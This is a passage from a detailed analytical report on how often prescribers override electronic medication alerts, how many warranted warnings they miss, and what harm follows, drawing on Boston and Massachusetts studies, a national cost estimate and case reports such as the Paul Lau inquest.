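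More oddly, the initial screening could put a doctor who planned to monitor a risky combination at a disadvantage to one who gave no explanation. A panel treated many drug pairs as inappropriate whatever the patient's circumstances, including fluoxetine (an antidepressant) with sumatriptan (a migraine drug). But if the prescriber had chosen "already tolerated", "no reasonable alternatives" or "other", the case went on to chart review. The study's counts imply that all 78 "already tolerated" overrides and all 80 marked "other" with no explanation were classed as appropriate. Of the 218 overrides in which the prescriber promised to monitor, 97 were not.

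Cho and colleagues looked for evidence to support the reasons prescribers gave for overriding kidney alerts in the same practices. The most common reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Reviewers accepted 58 of 180 such overrides (32%), and sometimes found no record of the stable kidney function that would have supported the claim.

In the Boston intensive care units, "Will monitor" made up 177 of the 325 reasons given for overriding high-dose alerts. Wong and colleagues do not report whether the monitoring took place. It probably did more often than in primary care, because intensive care staff watch patients closely anyway, but the low monitoring rate in the Massachusetts practices is a good reason not to treat "Will monitor" as evidence that monitoring happened.

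Some override reasons contain useful information. Only 22 of 493 intensive care prescribers ever chose "Inaccurate warning", but when they chose it for allergy alerts, they were right in 40 of 48 cases. One alert matched a patient's recorded heparin allergy to an order for potassium chloride because both products contained saline.

### Which alerts are prescribers right to override?

The inpatient study summarized by AHRQ PSNet is the best single comparison because it covers six types of alert at a 793-bed Massachusetts teaching hospital in 2009–11. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate. The appropriate share was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts, 96.5% for allergy alerts, 82.5% for suggestions to use a drug on the hospital's preferred list and 62% for interaction alerts. It was 26.4% for advice to choose another drug because of the patient's age and 2.2% for similar advice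 based on kidney function.

The 60% is a poor estimate of how often the hospital's doctors were right to override an alert, because the researchers seem to have sampled the six alert types about equally rather than in proportion to how often doctors overrode them. A simple average of the six rates is 61%, close to the overall figure. At a hospital where most alerts are for duplicates, a much higher share of overrides will be justified, although prescribers may make just as many mistakes with kidney alerts.

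Cho and colleagues also found that most overrides of kidney alerts were mistakes. Prescribers in the Massachusetts practices overrode 3,221 of 4,120 such alerts in 2009–11, and reviewers judged 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. Appropriate overrides were typically for patients whose kidney function was close to the drug's threshold or had briefly dipped below it. Reviewers accepted just over a third of overrides for renewals, but only about one in 20 for drugs new to the patient.

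In the sample, 28.4% of frequent overriders' decisions were appropriate, close to the 31.6% for less frequent overriders. This is weak evidence that the 68.2% in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which comes entirely from prescribers with high override rates, would be similar among other prescribers. The pattern may differ for interaction alerts.

Reviewers in the larger study of outpatient alerts from the same years judged 12% of kidney overrides appropriate, according to the 2020 review. That study and the one by Cho and colleagues used alerts from the same electronic record, and both reported κ values of about 0.9. Differences in sampling may explain part of the gap between 12% and 29.4%, but by either figure, most of these overrides were inappropriate.

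The pattern reversed after a Boston hospital replaced its home-built system with a commercial one. Prescribers using the new system overrode all of the 2017–18 kidney alerts that EHRIntelligence describes. Researchers randomly sampled 300 alerts that advised a different dose and 300 that advised against the drug. They judged 90.5% of the dose overrides and 76.5% of the others appropriate.

More overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate because the alerts had become worse, not because prescribers had become better at handling them. The reviewers judged that only 12.5% of the dose alerts and 29.6% of the alerts against a drug should have appeared. According to the researchers, the new system did not calculate kidney function, adjust the dose automatically, recommend an alternative or consider other details about the patient. In the hospital's intensive care units, half of the overridden kidney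 alerts in 2016–17 concerned electrolytes such as potassium chloride, for which the old system had shown no such alerts. In those units, 27.0% of kidney overrides were appropriate in 2009–11 and 87.5% in 2016–17, according to the 2020 review.

Even when most overrides are appropriate, there can still be many mistakes. If the sample rates held for all the kidney alerts of 2017–18, that would mean about 3,500 mistaken overrides of dose advice and 1,200 of advice against a drug. Reviewers found five adverse drug events among the 600 sampled cases. Four followed inappropriate overrides, although these made up about a sixth of the sample. Other staff can catch a prescriber's mistake before it does harm. The 2025 review *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* concludes that prescribers may ignore interruptive kidney alerts, but that pharmacists who used electronic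 alerts to audit prescriptions prevented overdoses.

Overrides of alerts for the most dangerous interactions are the most likely to be mistakes. The Massachusetts study of high-priority interaction alerts from a newly installed commercial system ran from April 2016 to March 2017. It included a small group of highest-severity drug combinations whose alerts had previously been hard stops. Once prescribers could override these alerts, they did so 193 times, or 87.3% of the time. Reviewers examined all 193 overrides and judged only one appropriate.

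They also examined a sample of 371 overrides for other high-priority interactions and judged 68.7% appropriate. The published rate of appropriate overrides for both groups together is 45.4%. This gives far too much weight to the highest-severity alerts, which were about a third of the cases reviewed but little more than 1% of all the overrides. Weighting each group by its number of overrides gives about 68%.

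Judging by the rate of one in 193, the criteria seem to have allowed almost no exceptions for the highest-severity group. That may be reasonable for combinations a hospital had chosen to block. But interaction software can mistake a switch from one drug to another for a combination, as it did with anticoagulants in the Boston intensive care units. Reviewers who apply a strict rule about drug pairs could make the same mistake unless they check the timing.

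Patients received the drug after 423 of the 564 overrides examined, and 29 of these cases involved an adverse drug event. The event rate was 9.4% after overrides the reviewers judged inappropriate and 4.3% after those they judged appropriate. This difference provides some independent support for the reviewers' judgments, as their criteria seem to have identified riskier decisions, though appropriate overrides still carried some risk.

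### How many warranted alerts do prescribers miss?

The share of overrides that are mistakes leaves out the alerts that prescribers accepted. Estimating what share of important warnings prescribers missed requires comparing the mistaken overrides with all the alerts that warranted a change to the order. The high-dose alerts from the Boston intensive care units are an example.

The system showed 1,525 alerts. Prescribers overrode 1,418 and accepted 107. Reviewers judged 1,259 of the overrides appropriate and 159 inappropriate. Nobody reviewed the accepted alerts, but if every one of them was warranted, then

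warranted alerts = 107 + 159 = 266

positive predictive value = 266 ÷ 1,525 = 17%

missed share = 159 ÷ 266 = 60%

Of the 1,525 alerts, 1,259 were unwarranted, so a prescriber who overrode only those would have an override rate of 83%. A prescriber who also overrode every warranted alert would have a rate of 100%. Mistaken overrides can therefore raise the rate by at most 17 percentage points, and most of the actual 93% rate reflects the poor quality of the alerts.

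Many of the unnecessary alerts contradicted the hospital's own practice. Prescribers were right to override all 262 alerts for insulin infusions, and 426 of the 429 for continuous infusions of any drug. These infusions generally followed the hospital's dosing guidelines. The mistakes were concentrated in a few other drugs, including the antibiotic ceftazidime (25 of 45 overrides) and paracetamol (21 of 44). If the hospital had removed the 1,259 unnecessary alerts and prescribers had responded to the rest exactly as before, the override rate would have dropped from 93% to 60%. Prescribers would still have missed the same 159 warnings, or 60% of the warnings that were necessary.

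The missed share is thus a much better measure than the override rate of how many important warnings go unheeded, but it is less certain. If the reviewers' verdicts are right, the missed share was at least 60%. Some prescribers may have accepted alerts they could safely have overridden, and each such case reduces the number of warranted alerts without reducing the number missed. Others may have accepted an alert only temporarily. In the Seoul study *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, doctors soon re-entered most of the orders they had apparently withdrawn. If none of the 107 accepted alerts in Boston was warranted, the positive predictive value was 10% and prescribers missed every warranted alert.

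The estimate also depends on the reviewers' criteria. The missed share would be 43% if half of the 159 mistaken overrides were in fact justified, and 75% if stricter reviewers had found twice as many mistakes. The override rate would be 93% in either case.

The table applies the same calculation to the other alerts with both an override rate and a reviewed sample. The estimates are rough because they depend on the assumptions that all accepted alerts were warranted and that the sampled overrides represent the rest. The estimates for the outpatient kidney alerts are especially rough because that sample left out prescribers who had received few alerts.

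| Alerts | Override rate | Overrides that were mistakes | Alerts that were warranted (at most) | Warranted alerts missed (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function, outpatients, Massachusetts, 2009–11 | 78% | 71% | 77% | 72% |
| Highest-severity interactions, Massachusetts, 2016–17 | 87% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 87% |
| Other high-priority interactions, Massachusetts, 2016–17 | 96% | 31% | 34% | 88% |
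| High dose, intensive care, Boston, 2016–17 | 93% | 11% | 17% | 60% |
| Kidney function, change of dose, Boston, 2017–18 | 100% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 100% |
| Kidney function, avoid drug, Boston, 2017–18 | 100% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 100% |

Outpatient prescribers overrode 78% of kidney alerts, while intensive care prescribers overrode 93% of high-dose alerts, which by itself suggests that the outpatient prescribers paid more attention. But they missed at least 72% of the warranted alerts, compared with at least 60% in intensive care, where far more of the alerts deserved to be overridden. For the two groups of interaction alerts, prescribers missed almost the same share of warranted alerts (87% and 88%), although nearly all the highest-severity alerts were warranted and at most a third of the others were.

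## How often does an override lead to harm?

Reviewers who followed patients after an override have found an adverse drug event in roughly 1 to 5 of every 100 cases. The lowest rates come from the high-dose and kidney alerts in Boston, and the highest from the high-priority interaction alerts in Massachusetts. Most of the events that researchers describe in detail could have had a cause other than the drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies, but only five of them looked for adverse drug events, and three of those five took place in the intensive care units of one hospital, Brigham and Women's in Boston.

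### What counted as harm

One of the three Boston studies covered allergy, interaction, dose, age and kidney alerts from July 2016 to April 2017. Staff in six intensive care units overrode 88.5% of the 24,231 alerts. The researchers limited their review to kinds of alert that appeared often or warned of serious harm, which left 2,448 overrides from 712 hospital stays. Almost three-quarters of these concerned interactions, mostly between drugs that lengthen the QT interval on the heart tracing.

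Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides (66.8%). For each one, a reviewer searched the chart for the harm the alert had warned of, for as long as the order stayed active. Two reviewers who did not know whether the override was a mistake then decided whether the patient had no adverse drug event, a possible one or a definite one.

Of the 56 events found, 52 were only possibly caused by the drug. For example, an intensive care patient on a sedative may become delirious because of the illness rather than the sedative. The other four were definitely caused by the drug, a rate of one for every 612 overrides. Three of those four followed alerts for a drug on the patient's allergy list. In one case, the antibiotic vancomycin caused red man syndrome, a flushing reaction.

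The reviewers rated 50 of the 56 events as serious. Of these, 36 were prolonged QT intervals and 10 were changes in mental state. A QT interval above 500 milliseconds counted as an injury even if the patient's heart kept its normal rhythm. Many doctors would not call that harm, and the researchers acknowledge that other studies might have left it out. One event was life-threatening. The patient had a cardiac arrest after a trazodone override and later died.

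The researchers may also have missed some harm because they followed patients only until discharge. Muscle damage from simvastatin interactions, for example, usually takes longer to appear than a typical stay in intensive care.

### Does a mistaken override carry more risk?

The researchers reported 16.5 events per 100 mistaken overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, a sixfold difference. After they adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were 6.14 times as high after a mistaken override as after an appropriate one.

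*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* gives both rates "per 100 over-ridden alerts", but neither rate counts overrides after which the patient never received the drug. Both also appear to be simple averages of the rates that the paper lists separately for the five alert types.

| Alert type | Overrides reviewed | Events per 100 mistaken overrides, drug given | Events per 100 appropriate overrides, drug given |
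|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 277 | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Interaction | 1,806 | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Dose | 41 | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Age | 21 | 11.1 | 0 |
| Kidney function | 303 | 30.8 | 0 |

(11.5 + 11.4 + 17.6 + 11.1 + 30.8) ÷ 5 = 16.5

(0.6 + 2.0 + 11.1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 2.74

This kind of average gives the 21 overrides of age alerts as much weight as the 1,806 overrides of interaction alerts. Checking whether the sixfold difference holds when every override counts equally requires working back to the number of events.

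The small groups make this possible. Reviewers judged 23 of the 41 dose overrides to be mistakes, and the only fraction with a denominator of 23 or less that rounds to 17.6% is 3 out of 17. Among the 18 appropriate dose overrides, 11.1% could be 1 out of 9 or 2 out of 18. The study found four dose events in all, so it must be 1 out of 9. Similar reasoning for the other alert types, together with the totals of 56 events and 1,636 overrides after which patients got the drug, narrows the possibilities to these ranges:

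mistaken overrides: 28 to 37 events ÷ 450 = 6.2 to 8.2 per 100

appropriate overrides: 19 to 28 events ÷ 1,998 = 1.0 to 1.4 per 100

Events were therefore between four and nine times as common after mistaken overrides as after other overrides, even counting those after which nobody gave the drug. The published rates are too high for overrides as a whole, but the ratio between them is about right.

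The published 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 4.63 to 7.71, is too narrow. With only 56 events, the upper limit of an ordinary interval has to be at least 2.8 times the lower limit, but here it is only 1.7 times. An interval of about 3.6 to 10.5 would be more realistic. Even this wider range assumes that the overrides were independent, although there were more than three per hospital stay and a patient with a long QT interval could have had several.

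For QT interactions, the comparison is also partly circular, because the reviewers' criteria included the patient's QT interval before treatment. Reviewers were more likely to judge an override mistaken if the patient's interval was already close to 500 milliseconds, and such a patient was also more likely to cross 500 with or without the drug. Keeping the second pair of reviewers unaware of the verdict doesn't solve this, and the statistical adjustment did not include the QT interval before treatment.

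However, the difference remains without the interaction alerts, which presumably account for the QT events. For the other four types combined, the reconstructed counts are 11 to 16 events after 125 mistaken overrides and two after 517 appropriate ones. The numbers are small and most of the events were only possible ones, but the gap is wider than for interactions, where the ratio is between two and seven.

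Mistaken overrides were also associated with 2.25 more days in intensive care (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 3.98). This is weak evidence of harm because sicker patients stay longer and need more complicated prescriptions, and because the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing their data.

Wong, Amato and colleagues had found a similar pattern in an earlier study of the same hospital's intensive care units, *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*. They reviewed 47,449 overrides from 2009–11, when the hospital still used its home-built system. In a sample of 366 overrides after which patients received the drug, they found seven adverse drug events, which were more common after mistaken overrides (p = 0.0078).

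Reviewers found seven events in the 366 charts they examined, a rate of one in 52. The summary in AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) mentions the seven events and the 47,000 overrides but not the 366 charts, so a reader could easily conclude that one override in about 6,800 led to an event.

*Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no adverse drug events after 43 overrides of alerts for contraindicated combinations. These overrides took place after the hospital switched to a commercial system in 2015. The result is only partly reassuring, because if the true rate were 6.7%, or one in 15, a sample of 43 would still contain no events about one time in 20.

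### High doses and the checks that follow

Wong and colleagues studied high-dose alerts in the same units in 2016–17 and also reported more harm after mistaken overrides. They described the risk as four times as high (p < 0.001), but their counts do not support either figure for overrides in general.

| | Mistaken overrides | Appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 159 | 1,259 |
| Overrides after which the patient got the drug | 20 | 791 |
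| Adverse drug events | 1 | 10 |
| Events per 100 overrides, drug given | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Events per 100 overrides, all | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The fourfold difference comes from a single event among 20 patients' orders. Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used, asks how often chance alone would produce a result at least this uneven. If 11 events fell at random among the 811 overrides after which patients got the drug, the probability that at least one would land among the 20 mistaken ones is

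p = 1 − (791/811 × 790/810 × … × 781/801) ≈ 0.24

A difference this large would therefore arise by chance about a quarter of the time. With one event in 20, the true rate could be anything from about 0.1% to 25%.

The difference disappears across all 1,418 overrides. One of the 11 adverse drug events followed a mistaken override, close to the roughly 1.2 expected if mistakes did not affect the risk. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* nonetheless lists this study among those in which mistaken overrides increased adverse drug events.

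The result also depends on how the reviewers classified two similar cases. The one event after a mistaken override involved a patient with acute kidney injury who received 2 grams of the antibiotic cefepime every 12 hours, more than the hospital's guidelines allowed. The patient's mental state changed, and the doctors switched to another antibiotic. A second patient, whose kidney injury was improving, received 2 grams of the related antibiotic ceftazidime every eight hours. That patient's mental state also changed, and the doctors switched to the same replacement. The reviewers judged this override appropriate. If they had judged it a mistake, the p-value would have dropped from 0.24 to about 0.03.

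Most of the other events were side effects of doses that doctors had good reason to give. One patient needed a very high dose of Bactrim for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a fungal lung infection, and developed a dangerously high potassium level. Another patient's blood pressure fell to 74/45 after a dose of metoprolol that doctors had gradually increased. Five of the 11 events involved medicines that patients already took at home, including a sleeping pill and the sedative alprazolam. Wong and colleagues suggest that critical illness may have changed how these patients' bodies handled a dose they had previously tolerated, and a dose limit is a poor guide to that kind of risk. None of the 11 events was life-threatening or fatal.

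The clearest mistakes in the study were the 15 apparent entry errors. Eight involved vancomycin, two involved the epilepsy drug phenytoin, and the other five each involved a different drug, including morphine and paracetamol. At this hospital, a prescriber could enter vancomycin either as a final dose or as a dose per kilogram, which the computer converted to a total. The screen offered one or the other depending on whether the prescriber ordered the drug by itself or as part of a standard set of orders. Someone who meant to order 1,000 mg but entered it as milligrams per kilogram would have ordered 70,000 mg for a 70 kg patient. Adding an extra zero to the intended 1,000 mg would have made the order 10,000 mg.

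Prescribers overrode the alert in all 15 cases, although dose alerts are meant to catch exactly these errors. None of the 11 adverse drug events matches any of these cases, so either somebody stopped the orders or the patients came to no detectable harm. Wong and colleagues don't report which. They recommend a standard way of entering vancomycin doses, which would prevent the error without an alert.

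Later checks evidently stopped most of the mistaken high-dose orders that would otherwise have reached a patient. Even after appropriate overrides, patients got the drug only 62.9% of the time, since a patient may not need an "as needed" drug or the doctor may change the treatment. At that rate, patients would have received the drug after 100 of the mistaken overrides. They actually received it after 20, so later checks may have stopped about 80 of those 100 wrong doses.

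Prescribers may have made some of these corrections themselves. A prescriber could override the alert, spot the extra zero and replace the order a minute later. The log would still record an override, and the reviewers would still call it a mistake. The reviewers may also have judged the original dose wrong partly because it was later corrected, in which case the estimate of 80 is too high.

Later checks seem to catch fewer mistakes of other kinds. Judging from the reconstructed counts in the study of five alert types, patients received the drug after roughly 40% to 65% of mistaken overrides, most of which concerned interactions. Pharmacists may recognize a wrong dose more easily because it is visible in the order itself, whereas an interaction may be risky for one patient and acceptable for another.

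A pharmacist can also miss a warning that the prescriber missed. PSQH's *Case study* describes a fatal incident at the US hospital DeKalb Medical in which a pharmacist reviewing an order failed to notice an unsafe dose, even though the software had displayed an alert. The hospital's pharmacy director told inspectors that pharmacists may override such alerts by mistake because they see so many false alarms. If both the prescriber and the pharmacist are used to dismissing a warning, the pharmacist's review protects patients less than it appears to.

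Hospitals could measure more of this routinely by linking alert logs to the records nurses make when they give a drug. AHRQ PSNet's *Automated identification of antibiotic overdoses and adverse drug events* (2018) describes researchers who started from antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts and used the administration records to find overdoses that had reached patients. This method excludes overdoses that were ordered but never given, although someone still has to read the chart to decide whether an overdose did harm.

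### From one hospital to the whole country

*The national cost of adverse drug events* (2018) estimates that mistaken overrides led to about 196,600 adverse drug events among adult inpatients in the United States in 2014. The researchers started with 40,990 adult inpatients at Brigham and Women's, who had 1,639,294 medication orders, or about 40 each. They used regression models and national data on hospital stays to estimate the number of orders nationwide, then applied rates from published studies. The table shows their basic model, with the rate each step implies.

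| Step | National estimate for 2014 | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adult inpatient discharges | 29.7 million | |
| Medication orders | 1.07 billion | 36 per discharge |
| Alerts | 78.8 million | 7.4 per 100 orders |
| Mistaken overrides | 5.5 million | 7 per 100 alerts |
| Adverse drug events | 196,600 | 3.6 per 100 mistaken overrides |
| Cost of treating them | $871 million to $1.8 billion | about $4,400 to $9,200 per event |

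The researchers call their cost range cautious because it leaves out lawsuits and what the injuries cost patients. They also estimate that doctors and pharmacists spent 175,000 hours responding to the alerts, which works out at eight seconds per alert, and that this time cost $16.9 million. That is at most 2% of the estimated cost of the injuries from wrongly dismissed alerts. The time estimate doesn't include any effect of the alerts on prescribers' concentration.

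The weakest assumption is that rates from Boston hold for the rest of the country. Alert rates vary widely between hospitals. The estimate implies 7.4 alerts per 100 orders, but *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports 10.5 in a Seoul emergency department in 2019–20, and *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 323.9 for inpatients at two Saudi hospitals. Even at Brigham and Women's, the number of alerts rose about fivefold after the change of system in 2015.

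Using the Saudi alert rate in the model and leaving the other steps unchanged would give an estimate of 8.7 million adverse drug events from mistaken overrides in American hospitals, or nearly one for every three discharges. That is implausibly high because the calculation applies the same 7% rate of mistaken overrides however many alerts there are, even though most of the extra alerts in a broad system are unnecessary.

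Mistaken overrides per 100 orders should vary less between hospitals. The national estimate implies 0.5. In Seoul, reviewers judged only 7.3% of 382 alerts clinically relevant, so if doctors had overridden every relevant alert, they would have made at most about 0.8 mistaken overrides per 100 orders. The comparison is rough, because the Seoul sample was of often-overridden alerts and emergency patients differ from other inpatients, but it gives no reason to think the Boston figure is far off.

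The estimate depends much more on how often a mistaken override leads to harm. The researchers used a rate equivalent to 3.6 events per 100. In the high-dose study, the rate was one in 159 (about 0.6 per 100), which would reduce the national total to about 35,000 events. The rate reconstructed from the study of five alert types, 6.2 to 8.2 per 100, would raise the total to between 340,000 and 450,000. At the same cost per event, the annual cost could range from about $150 million to $4.1 billion.

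The higher total is less believable because it applies a rate from intensive care to every ward and includes possible events and QT intervals that may have needed no treatment. Even if all four definite events in the intensive care study followed mistaken overrides, the definite rate would be less than 1 per 100, or fewer than 50,000 events nationally. But the lower total depends on only one event and on an alert type for which later checks seem to have worked unusually well.

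Every version of the calculation also attributes all the events to the override, although some would presumably have happened anyway. In the study of five alert types, similar events followed appropriate overrides at a rate of 1.0 to 1.4 per 100. The model applies Boston's alert rate to every discharge in the country in 2014, including those from any hospital that had not yet installed such alerts.

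AHRQ PSNet's *An empirical model to estimate the potential impact of medication safety alerts* summarizes an analysis of more than 270,000 outpatient prescriptions from a commercial prescribing system. The alerts probably prevented more than 400 adverse drug events, but it took over 300 alerts to prevent each one. At that rate, a doctor who saw ten alerts a day could work for more than a month before one of them prevented an adverse drug event. The national inpatient estimate implies one adverse drug event from a mistaken override for every 400 alerts shown.

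## What happened in individual cases where an overridden alert came before an injury?

In the best-documented cases, the overridden alert was one of many, and several people missed the error afterwards. Full investigations are rare. One of the most detailed covers the death of Paul Lau, 54, at Macquarie University Hospital in Sydney on 19 June 2015, less than 12 hours after a routine knee operation. His anaesthetist had entered another patient's medicines in Lau's chart, overriding 22 alerts. The coroner reconstructed the events almost minute by minute in *Inquest into the death of Paul Lau* (O'Sullivan, 2018).

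### Twenty-two alerts in five minutes

The hospital had introduced its order entry system, TrakCare, about seven weeks earlier. By 1:25 pm Lau was in the recovery room, and the anaesthetist had started on the next patient, a woman with chronic pain who regularly wore a patch of fentanyl, a strong opioid. At 1:52 he opened Lau's chart to order some fluids he had forgotten. He apparently never closed it, and three minutes later he began ordering the woman's medicines in Lau's chart.

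| Time | Orders | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1:55 pm | 8 medicines | 11 |
| 1:59 pm | 2 medicines and fluids | 6 |
| 2:00 pm | 5 medicines | 5 |

The system produced 22 alerts for 16 orders, or about 138 per 100 orders. It showed each batch of alerts together, with the override box ticked by default. Three times, the anaesthetist chose "consultant's decision" from the menu of reasons, entered his password and continued. His orders included a patient-controlled fentanyl pump and a fentanyl patch of the highest available strength, 100 micrograms an hour. Nothing in Lau's record suggested that he had ever taken an opioid.

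The findings do not specify what the 22 alerts warned of. Some were probably for duplicate orders, because Lau's chart ended up with two orders for paracetamol and two for an antibiotic. A warning that the patient was already on paracetamol would have been a sign that the wrong chart was open. But prescribers are right to override duplicate alerts more often than other kinds. The fentanyl patch itself may not have triggered an alert, since the hospital added alerts for opioid patches only after Lau's death.

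Staff had many more chances to catch the error.

| Time | Check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly after 2:00 pm | A pharmacist dispensed the patch | She knew it was the strongest available, but expected another pharmacist and the ward's doctors to review it |
| 2:05 pm | A recovery nurse started the pump | She did not ask why nobody had mentioned it at handover |
| Before 3:30 pm | A nurse phoned the anaesthetist because the woman's chart contained no orders | He assumed that the system had failed to save them |
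| About 4:00 pm | A ward nurse phoned him about the duplicate orders in Lau's chart | He told her to stop the extra paracetamol and did not ask what else was on the list |
| 4:58 pm | Two nurses checked the patch against the order and Lau's wristband | Everything matched, so they applied it |
| About 7:40 pm | The anaesthetist visited Lau and saw the patch and the pump | He assumed that another doctor had ordered the pump and that Lau already used patches at home |
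| 12:20 am | A nursing assistant found Lau drowsy, with shallow breathing | A nurse told her to increase his oxygen and said she would come after giving another patient's medicine |

Lau stopped breathing soon afterwards, and a doctor pronounced him dead at 12:56 am. He died of aspiration pneumonia caused by drug toxicity, most likely from fentanyl. AJP's *NSW man died after electronic prescribing error, inquest hears* reports that a lawyer assisting the coroner suggested there had been more than 15 missed opportunities to detect the error.

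O'Sullivan mainly blamed a "persistent failure of critical thinking" among the staff. She found that the anaesthetist had not paid proper attention to the alerts, and that the software had made the original mistake easier to make but had not caused the death. She recommended that the hospital look for safe ways to show fewer alerts, rank them and remove the default batch override.

Fewer alerts might not have saved Lau. At the bedside that evening, the anaesthetist had no alerts to distract him, yet he saw a patch and a pump that he did not remember ordering for this patient and explained them away. The ticked box may also have mattered more than the number of alerts, because it made dismissing eleven alerts no more work than dismissing one.

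### One hundred overrides and a change of plan

In a 2013 article in *Pediatrics*, *A clinical case of electronic health record drug alert fatigue*, Carspecken and colleagues at Stanford University described a different kind of failure, in which the alerts had been wrong for weeks before one of them mattered. HealthExec's *Study examines negative consequences of EHR alert fatigue* gives the sequence of events.

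A two-year-old boy in intensive care at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital had a recorded allergy to a sulfonamide antibiotic. He needed chlorothiazide and furosemide, two drugs that remove excess fluid from the body and are chemically related to that antibiotic. The system warned of a possible cross-reaction, and over a month staff overrode more than 100 of these alerts. Then the boy got worse, and his doctors began to suspect a real allergic reaction. They added furosemide to his recorded allergies, but he continued to receive it for one more night.

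The extra doses made the boy's peeling rash harder to diagnose and treat. He later developed fungal pneumonia, respiratory failure and septic shock, and died. Carspecken and colleagues wrote that the overrides "further confused the situation", which is a weaker claim than saying the overrides caused his death.

The boy turned out not to be allergic to sulfonamide drugs. Furosemide is a sulfonamide, so a warning that he was allergic to it was probably wrong, though it matched what his doctors believed at the time. Continuing the drug was still a mistake, because they had good reason to avoid it until they knew more.

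Carspecken and colleagues blame the "deluge of overrides" for making staff insensitive to the alerts. The sequence of events fits that explanation, but it would also fit if the night staff had not heard about the change of plan. Cancelling the furosemide order when recording the allergy would have prevented the extra doses, however many alerts staff had seen before. The hospital's doctors, pharmacists and computing specialists later worked with the software company to improve its allergy alerts.

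### A heart rhythm that was already abnormal

The one life-threatening event in the Boston intensive care study of five alert types followed an overridden alert about combining trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, with ritonavir, an HIV drug the patient had been taking at home. Ritonavir can slow the breakdown of trazodone, and high levels of trazodone can lengthen the QT interval. Quetiapine, which the patient had just started for agitation, can lengthen it too. The patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which the heart cannot pump blood, and died a few days later.

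The patient's QT interval was already 535 milliseconds on admission, above the study's 500-millisecond threshold for injury. The cardiac arrest might therefore have happened without trazodone, and the reviewers classed the drug as only a possible cause. But a combination that adds a small risk for most patients is more dangerous for someone whose QT interval is already that long, which strengthens the argument that the prescriber should have reconsidered the order.

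Staff in the study saw an average of about seven alerts per hospital stay. The boy at Stanford had far more, although an average is a poor guide to how many alerts any one prescriber saw that day.

### The Pennsylvania reports

*Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology* (Grissinger, 2015) analysed hospitals' error reports to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, a state agency, from 2013 and 2014. It excluded reports in which an override was clinically necessary or had not led to the error, which left 583.

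Most of these reports (449, or 77.0%) involved automated dispensing cabinets, which store medicines on the ward. Overriding a cabinet means taking out a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order, so the nurse may not have dismissed any warning. Only 48 reports (8.2%) involved prescribers' order entry systems alone. Including pharmacists' order systems brings the total to 70, and in 13 of those, the prescriber and the pharmacist had both overridden the same type of alert for the same order.

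More than three-quarters of the 583 errors reached the patient, but only two (0.3%) caused harm. The published totals do not show which technology was involved in those two, so it is unclear whether either came from order entry.

Some reports clearly show a correct warning being dismissed. In one, a pharmacist accidentally typed a patient's weight into the dose field for heparin, which prevents blood clots, making the rate 74 units per kilogram per hour instead of 13. The pharmacist overrode a dose alert. A nurse then tried to program the infusion pump automatically, got another alert and programmed it by hand. The patient received 5,476 units in an hour instead of 962.

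In another report, a doctor ordered enoxaparin, a close relative of heparin, for an emergency patient with a recorded heparin allergy. The doctor overrode the alert, commenting that the patient did not have a true allergy. By the next morning the patient's platelets, which help blood to clot, had fallen to 30,000 per microlitre, far below normal. Heparin can cause this reaction, so the alert may well have been right, but the report is too short to rule out another cause.

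Later checks sometimes caught the error. One doctor ordered 7.5 mg of warfarin without cancelling a standing order for 4 mg, and dismissed the duplicate alert as "Not clinically significant". A pharmacist stopped the old order before the patient could receive a combined 11.5 mg.

### What cases can and cannot establish

A good case report can prove that the system showed a correct warning and that someone dismissed it. In 2013, a patient at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) received about 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic after both the prescriber and a pharmacist dismissed dose alerts. Even a single case like this shows that a correct alert can fail to stop a very large overdose.

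Individual cases cannot show how often an overridden alert is followed by an injury, because almost nobody investigates an override that does no harm. The 15 apparent entry errors in the Boston high-dose study led to no detected injury, but some were probably as serious as errors that have led to inquests elsewhere.

Harmful overrides often go unreported too. Pennsylvania has about 4% of the US population, so its share of the 196,600 adverse drug events in the national estimate for 2014 would be nearly 8,000 a year. The low rate of harm in the high-dose study would reduce that to about 1,400 a year. Even if that lower figure were ten times too high, Pennsylvania would have had nearly 300 events over the two years, but Grissinger's reports include at most two.

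His search could find only reports that contained some form of the word "override" or that an analyst had tagged. It could miss a report from a nurse who described a patient's bleeding but did not know that a doctor had dismissed an alert the day before. In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) searched a national database of safety incidents and found only 127 reports that specifically attributed an incident to electronic prescribing. HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026) describes many of them as incomplete, and in some it was unclear what had happened. HSSIB suggests that staff may not recognize the software's role when they write the report, may fear blame or may doubt that reporting will change anything.

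A search for overridden alerts also misses patients whose doctors saw no alert. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Disabling prescribing system alerts may have led to hospital paracetamol overdose* describes the death of Paula Hughes, aged 55, in January 2022. On three or four occasions, staff at a London hospital had given her paracetamol with co-codamol, which also contains paracetamol. Two doctors, two nurses and a pharmacist missed the duplication. In its December 2025 response to the coroner, NHS England assumed that the hospital had not switched on the duplicate alert, and saw a "reasonable likelihood" that the alert would have prevented the error.

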